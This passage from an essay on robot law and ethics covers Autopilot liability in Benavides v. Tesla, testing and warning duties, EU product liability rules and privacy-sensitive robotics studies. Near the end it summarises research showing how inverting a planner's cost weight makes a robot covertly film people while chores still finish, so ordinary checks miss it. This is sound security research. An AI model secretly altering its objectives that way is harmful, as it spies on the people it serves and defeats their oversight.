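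Smart and colleagues admit that they have not worked out which tests matter most or what counts as failure. They also ask whether developers must collect data everywhere a robot might be used, and how to ensure that simulator results carry over to the real world. Without good answers, they write, "we are really just kicking the can down the road". The question about simulators is especially awkward because the earlier paper expects developers to run the scenario tests largely in simulation. Still, a court can decide an easy case without a complete theory of testing. Recording on a few moonlit nights takes little effort, and a robot used at night will operate under a full moon about twelve times a year.

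### Drivers who stop watching

The Society of Automotive Engineers divides driving automation into six levels. A Level 0 car gives warnings, such as when a vehicle is in the blind spot. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on a human driver, though a Level 4 car can drive itself only in certain conditions.

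Drivers can misjudge even Level 1 automation. Cruise control that slows down behind another car only measures the distance to whatever is in front of its sensor, but it gives the impression that it knows about traffic. Glass on the back of the vehicle ahead, or a long, thin object sticking out of it, can defeat the sensor, and the average driver is unlikely to notice.

At higher levels of automation, the main difficulty is what some people call the handoff problem. When a car does most of the driving, people relax, so they are poorly prepared to take over. According to the 2021 article, Ford engineers monitoring the company's self-driving cars dozed off so often that Ford announced it would skip Level 3. If engineers can't stay alert when it is their job, an instruction in the owner's manual won't do much to keep commuters alert.

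Smart and colleagues conclude that where a warning cannot work, the procurer must make the technology safe regardless of what the user does, or start the design over. A company that sells the system anyway is at fault. This is the most demanding part of the theory, and it is a rule about design rather than education. Read strictly, it could rule out most Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Smart and colleagues don't say how many inattentive drivers it takes to show that a warning has failed.

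The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made similar recommendations after the 2016 crash. It urged makers of Level 2 systems to limit use of the systems to the conditions they were designed for and to better detect whether drivers are engaged. It sent the report to six carmakers. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Tesla did not respond.

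### The Florida verdict

That order came in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a good case for checking the theory. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit and taken the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. An attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car had about 150 feet to go.

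In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reported that the jurors set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages don't show which arguments persuaded the jurors, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defect, that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and that it did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and infers that the jury agreed with both.

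Neither theory is about a syntactic failure. In 2019 the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never engaged its emergency brakes. This looks more like a semantic failure, since McGee believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Tesla replied that its collision systems were designed only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If so, the software did what Tesla intended, and the failure was in what McGee had been led to expect.

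There was plenty of evidence that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee had never read it, and the plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic version was hard to access. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they left out what could happen to a driver who ignored them. Tesla also undermined the manual in its advertising. It claimed in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, though there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

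The two main theories fit the rule about redesign best. Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads where its own manual ruled out the steering feature, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The plaintiffs argued that Cadillac's system already prevented use outside its intended conditions. As for attentiveness, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each time losing Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's records therefore already contained evidence that the warnings weren't working on this driver.

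Tesla (2025) asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that McGee alone caused it, and that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features. The argument about causation has some merit, since the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Judge Bloom still upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

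Tesla tends to settle, so there are few other verdicts to compare. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. A company that gives its product a misleading name will have trouble relying on its warnings.

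*Benavides* doesn't show that courts need the education theory. The plaintiffs went to trial on strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, so they could win compensation without proving negligence. In practice, strict liability and negligence differ less than this suggests. One of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to what a court would ask in a negligence case.

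### Who should pay

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) for a purer form of strict liability when a driverless car causes harm and nobody can establish fault. Smart and colleagues quote his four reasons. Compensating people injured through no fault of their own is valuable in itself. The car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through prices. Strict liability saves everyone the enormous expense of litigating fault that can't be established. And companies may innovate more readily under a predictable rule than under one that depends on a "quixotic search" for blame.

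*Benavides* strongly supports the argument about expense. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the judge's main pre-trial order runs to 98 pages. The education theory would probably add to the expense, because the parties would need experts to argue about which tests a reasonable developer would have run. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to test, since they pay for whatever harm the tests would have prevented. But strict liability would not have made *Benavides* simple, because a human was at the wheel and the court would still have had to decide whether the car or the driver caused the crash.

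Smart and colleagues call the case for strict liability compelling in certain contexts. They offer their theory as an additional way to justify shifting the loss, and suggest that courts and industry might find it more attractive. The theory is most useful for dividing liability among companies. Vladeck himself noted that the sensors and computers most prone to undetectable failure may not come from the carmaker. If a carmaker and a sensor supplier blame each other, it helps to know whether the supplier disclosed that its sensor has trouble detecting white objects against a bright sky.

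The theory is weaker at protecting people from blame. Smart and colleagues write that if a company clearly warns users not to operate a robot in untested environments, fault for any harm there rests more justifiably with the user or procurer. They add that the warning must let the user reasonably avoid the harm, and they prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers. Even so, a company has an incentive to write warnings instead of fixing the product, and an injured user can be left with no compensation. According to the Marquette post, if McGee had been the plaintiff, his 67% share of the fault would have prevented him from recovering anything in most states.

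Bystanders have a worse problem, because the theory gives them no role. Developers, procurers and end-users can educate one another, but nobody could have warned Benavides Leon about Autopilot. The same is true of the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, while its supervising driver watched a TV show on her phone. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault* turns the four failures into questions about that crash, such as whether the developers had told the carmaker that the sensors might miss a jaywalker and whether the driver knew she should be ready to brake. These are sensible questions for dividing responsibility, but if a well-warned driver was to blame, the victim's family has to collect from the driver, who may have far less money than the company.

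The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs inside a machine or on a remote server, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive is still narrower than Vladeck's proposal because the victim normally has to prove the defect. If a defective product and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the third party. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensatory damages instead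 of a third of it.

The directive's preamble also rules out relying on warnings alone to make an otherwise defective product safe, which is close to Smart and colleagues' rule about redesign. Testing still matters under the directive. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A firm that had tested its security robot only on moonless nights would struggle to prove this if the fault appeared at every full moon.

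## Privacy around robots

A robot can harm people without any defect or accident. A warehouse security robot films every employee it passes. A telepresence robot lets a person see, speak and move around in a distant place, and its operator can drive it into someone's bedroom. Smart has studied such problems mainly with Grimm and Rueben. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) defines privacy-sensitive robotics as the study of privacy issues in robotics and how to mitigate them.

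Phones and laptops have cameras too, but their owners decide where to put them. Hubers, Andrulis, Smart and colleagues (2015) point out in *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* that people who don't want to be seen in the shower over Skype leave the laptop outside the bathroom. With a telepresence robot, the person at the other end decides where the camera goes. An autonomous robot can enter a room and record it with nobody steering. People also tend to respond to machines socially, so a robot can make someone feel watched even if nobody is looking through its camera.

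### What a rule about data would miss

Privacy is too broad for a single experiment to measure, so Rueben and his co-authors divided it into four kinds, using earlier work in law, psychology and medicine.

| Kind of privacy | What it includes | Example with a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informational | Invasion, collection, processing and dissemination of personal information | A vacuum cleaner maps a home and its maker sells the floor plan |
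| Physical | Personal space, territory, modesty | A robot rolls into a bedroom while someone is undressing |
| Psychological | Freedom from interrogation, psychological distance | A care robot keeps asking a patient why she is sad |
| Social | Solitude, intimacy, anonymity, reserve, choice of company, freedom from public gaze | A companion robot follows a couple around, so they are never alone together |

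A law that stopped home robots from storing or transmitting recordings would protect the floor plan and the patient's answers. The robot could still enter the bedroom, question the patient, and be in the room with the couple. Rueben and colleagues suggest measuring modesty by asking whether someone alone with a PR2 robot that is staring at them would feel comfortable changing a shirt. Some people presumably wouldn't, even if the robot's camera were unplugged.

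Coggins (2024) argues in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* that robot ethicists recognize only informational harms and so overlook people's need to withdraw from social contact now and then. Focus groups described in HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* suggest that people may want guaranteed time without a robot in the room, even if they can switch it off.

A skeptic could object that a robot with no operator and no memory doesn't affect privacy, because it gives nobody access to anything. Smart himself has compared robots to toasters, which people don't need a rest from. The objection fails only if people react differently to robots than to toasters, which researchers can test.

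A robot sometimes has to sense more to protect someone's privacy. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a robot tutor gave 40 people a Japanese lesson. While a stranger sat two meters from the learner, the robot delivered two scripted insults about the learner's pronunciation and handwriting. It spoke them aloud to half the learners, but for the other half it scanned the room with its camera, turned away from the stranger and showed the same words silently on its screen. Learners rated the second version as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, though the evidence that it spared them embarrassment was inconclusive. A strict limit on camera use would have favored the spoken version.

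### The same robot with a different operator

In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2017), Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues tested how much people's privacy concerns depend on who operates the robot. In four online experiments, participants read a short paragraph about the operator and then watched an animated PR2 robot in a home.

In Study 1, the robot opened a refrigerator, looked inside and closed it. Of the 64 participants, 31 read that the operator was their sister, who was seeing their remodeled kitchen for the first time. The other 33 read that she was a home appraiser they had spoken to once by phone. The sister group was more comfortable, by *d* = 0.85, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the sister group were more comfortable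 than the average person in the appraiser group. The appraiser group also felt more strongly that they should be at home while it happened, and many of them called her "nosy".

Study 2 showed each participant both versions, with the appraiser now a home inspector. The researchers analyzed 41 responses and again found more comfort with the sister, with a partial eta squared of .315. This statistic is

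variation due to the framing ÷ (variation due to the framing + unexplained variation).

When everyone sees both versions, the unexplained variation excludes consistent differences between people, such as one person's low scores for every robot. The figure therefore does not mean that the operator's identity explained 31.5% of all the variation in comfort, and it isn't on the same scale as the *d* from Study 1.

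Study 3 moved the scene to a game of chess in the living room, where the operator was either a friend and regular opponent or a stranger from a chess website. The 61 participants gave higher ratings with the friend for the operator's manners, the robot's speed and how welcome the robot's presence was. Effect sizes (partial eta squared) ran from .584 to .607. Ratings of how welcome the robot was differed by an average of 1.53 points on a nine-point scale. General attitudes to telepresence robots mattered even more, since a one-point difference in attitude went with about as large a change as swapping the friend for the stranger.

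Only Study 4 measured privacy concerns directly. Its 65 participants imagined that someone who couldn't attend their party, either a close friend or a person they had met that day, was touring their home by robot. In four clips, the robot made eye contact, looked in a desk drawer, picked up a family photo and entered a messy bedroom with underwear in view. Participants were more concerned about the new acquaintance on every measure. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were .652 for worries about personal images and information spreading, .618 for embarrassment about the mess, .481 for interference with belongings and .443 for difficulty being alone. The effect showed no sign of fading over the four clips. When asked which clip worried them most, 45 participants chose the desk drawer and two chose the eye contact.

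That ranking gives some support to people who think data and territory matter most. But a clip of about 30 seconds shows a drawer being opened much better than it shows what months of unwanted company are like.

The studies have other limits. The participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and they imagined the homes and relationships without a robot in the room. The researchers measured what people said rather than what they did. In the refrigerator studies, the operator's reason for being there changed along with her identity, and a building inspector has less obvious reason to look in a refrigerator than a curious sister does. The chess and party studies avoid this problem because the friend and the stranger came for the same purpose. People who saw both versions could probably guess what the researchers were comparing, but those in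 Study 1 saw only one. The experiments are good evidence that the operator's identity matters, though they don't show how much it would matter in a real home.

### Strangers at the controls

Companies now sell home robots that strangers may operate. NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that it would reach American homes in late 2026, with human operators steering it at first. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it in October as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but according to Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, it still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

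Willow Garage had tried something similar with its Heaphy project, in which Mechanical Turk workers operated robots remotely. The project closed partly because of privacy concerns, according to *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015). The University of Washington researchers asked 50 people what would worry them about a remote worker running a robot in their home. Privacy came up in 22 answers before the survey mentioned it, and harm to people or property came up in 18. But one respondent said she hadn't thought of credit cards or mail as a privacy concern until she read the later questions. A buyer who agrees to remote operation on the day of purchase may not have thought of credit cards or mail either.

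The operator will be a stranger to most owners, which was the condition that people in the framing studies liked least. Rueben and colleagues recommend that designers consider how a robot's appearance, speech and advertising could encourage a better impression. A company could abuse this advice by introducing its operator by first name, with a friendly photo and a few personal details. Customers would probably relax, although she could see just as much as before. Telling people who is operating the robot is useful if they can also refuse the operator or limit what she sees.

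Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 36 people from 15 American households to design protections for a shared robot. They met in a laboratory furnished like a living room, where a researcher controlled the robot so that it could act out the participants' ideas. The participants didn't trust robots or their makers to respect their data. They wanted physical covers for the sensors, clear signals when the sensors were on, recordings kept in the home, and rules about which rooms the robot could enter at what times.

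Participants might not use all of these protections. Their willingness depended on how useful the robot was, how much effort the protections took, whether the household agreed and how attached they had become to the robot. Fourteen of the 15 households included an adult with a four-year degree. Nobody lived with the robot, so the study is better evidence of what people would ask for than of what they would do after living with a robot for a year.

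### Filters and forbidden rooms

For We Robot 2016, Rueben and Smart surveyed possible privacy protections. The University of Miami's *Matthew Rueben and William D. Smart on 'Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction'* describes three groups, which limit what a robot perceives, where it goes and what it handles. It adds that most kinds of privacy are subjective, so researchers have to test protections on people.

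Hubers and colleagues distinguished three aims for hiding objects in video: the operator can't tell that an object is there, can't tell what it is, or can't make out its details. They then filmed an office from a robot and had 140 people watch the video with different filters. The hidden objects included two laptops, a cardboard box in a hallway, and copies of *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a bookshelf.

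The best filter depended on the aim. Painting over the laptops with the surrounding colors best hid that they were there, since a blurred laptop is still recognizable. Blacking out the doorway worked best for the hallway. Blurring worked best for the books, because viewers could still count them but not read the embarrassing titles. In a second study, the filters protected privacy without making the remote user worse at the task. However, the researchers added the first study's filters afterwards in video-editing software, so that study did not test whether a robot could find the private objects on its own.

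Butler and colleagues avoided that problem by filtering the whole image. They reasoned that people need remote operators for the objects that software can't recognize. Respondents preferred a filter that merges neighboring pixels of similar color into patches, which removes text but keeps the outlines an operator needs for picking things up. In the one task studied, filtering greatly improved privacy and slightly reduced performance, and the loss in performance shrank as operators gained experience. Vision-language models now recognize many more household objects than software did in 2015, so hiding only the private ones has become more practical, but any private object the model misses, such as a bank statement, stays fully visible.

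In March 2017, 15 roboticists, social scientists and legal scholars met in Vienna for the first workshop on privacy-sensitive robotics. In *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, Rueben, Aroyo, Smart and colleagues drew seven research themes from the workshop: data privacy, manipulation and deception, trust, blame and transparency, law, theories of privacy, and especially private settings such as homes and hospitals. Their technical suggestions include keeping robots out of bedrooms at night and mounting cameras too low to see documents on a desk, though a robot with a low camera may be unable to see a table it needs to clear. They also suggest doing any blurring in the camera's own firmware, which the robot's operating system can't reach, so that someone who hacks the robot gets only the blurred picture.

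Filters also don't control where a robot looks. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (Shome, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) shows how easily someone could change where it looks. Motion-planning software usually picks the path that minimizes some quantity, often just length. To make a robot discreet, the paper's method multiplies the length of each stretch by a weight *w*, greater than 1, if the camera would see a private area, and divides it by *w* if not.

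Suppose one route to the kitchen is 10 meters long and keeps everyone out of view, while another is 11 meters long and has a person in view for 6 of them. With *w* = 2, the first has a weighted length of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and the second 6 × 2 + 5 ÷ 2 = 14.5, so the robot takes the first. If someone swaps the multiplication and the division, the weighted lengths become 20 and 13, and the robot takes the second route and films the person. An owner would hardly notice the extra meter. In the paper's simulations too, spying sometimes lengthened the robot's path only slightly. Checking whether the robot finishes its chores would not reveal the problem, though inspecting the stored video might.

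### Reactions to robots as a basis for law

Smart warns lawmakers against the android fallacy, yet in his privacy research he studies people who respond to robots socially. The framing studies conflict little with his warning, because participants watched the same robot make the same movements and their comfort changed with the person using it. Someone can object to a stranger using a robot to look through her drawers without having any view about the robot's mind.

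The conflict is sharper in *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), which Smart also co-wrote. Three of its five design principles for home robots could apply to any database: collect little data, state the purpose and limit the use. A fourth calls for continuing feedback to users and participation by them. The fifth, "honest anthropomorphism", means roughly that a robot's human-like features should not mislead people about what it does. A robot that closed its eyelids while a camera in its chest kept recording would violate it. This rule makes sense only because people interpret a robot's eyelids as they would a person's.

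A rule can depend on people's reaction to something without endorsing the belief behind it. In *United States v. Martinez-Jimenez* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a bank robber's toy gun counted as a dangerous weapon even though it could not shoot, partly because people who think it is real may respond with violence. Honest anthropomorphism likewise puts a duty on the manufacturer to protect the person in the room, not the robot. Hartzog (2015) proposed a suitable legal route in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, which is for the Federal Trade Commission to apply its existing powers against deceptive business practices to consumer robots. If customers misunderstand what a robot's closed eyes mean, that would be evidence against the company, as it would be with a misleading label.

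In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) doubts that people can attribute mental states to a robot without believing those states are real, a common assumption that makes such reactions seem harmless. If he is right, some owners who feel watched may believe, at least in part, that the robot is watching them. That would make deception a more serious problem, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for giving robots a legal status, because an owner's belief that a machine has a mind is poor evidence that it has one.

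Richards and Smart's advice to legislate for a robot's function and not its form needs a qualification. Calo argued in *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) that human-like interfaces raise privacy concerns apart from any data they collect, because people react as though someone were present. If so, a robot's human-like form can be part of its function. The same liability rules should apply whether a humanoid or a wheeled warehouse robot runs over someone's foot, but a regulator could reasonably treat the two differently in a changing room if workers behave differently around them.

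*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* reports an experiment with a camera, a stationary robot and a mobile robot. People protected their privacy most around the camera, although the researchers had expected them to do so most around the mobile robot. If people are less guarded around a robot that records just as much as a camera, the robot may need a more conspicuous warning light than the camera does.

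The 2017 workshop paper goes further than these rules require. It describes the risk that families will speak freely around a trusted robot whose recordings the police can then search with a warrant, or perhaps without one if a company holds them. It raises the option of treating the robot as a close family member who need not testify against the household. A more extreme option is to make robots "electronic persons", so that police would have to question them instead of searching their memory. The paper leaves both options for legal scholars to assess, but they come close to the mistake that Smart warns lawmakers about. In practice, questioning a robot would still mean searching its data. A legislature could protect the family more directly by restricting access to recordings made inside a home, whether by a robot, a doorbell or a baby monitor.
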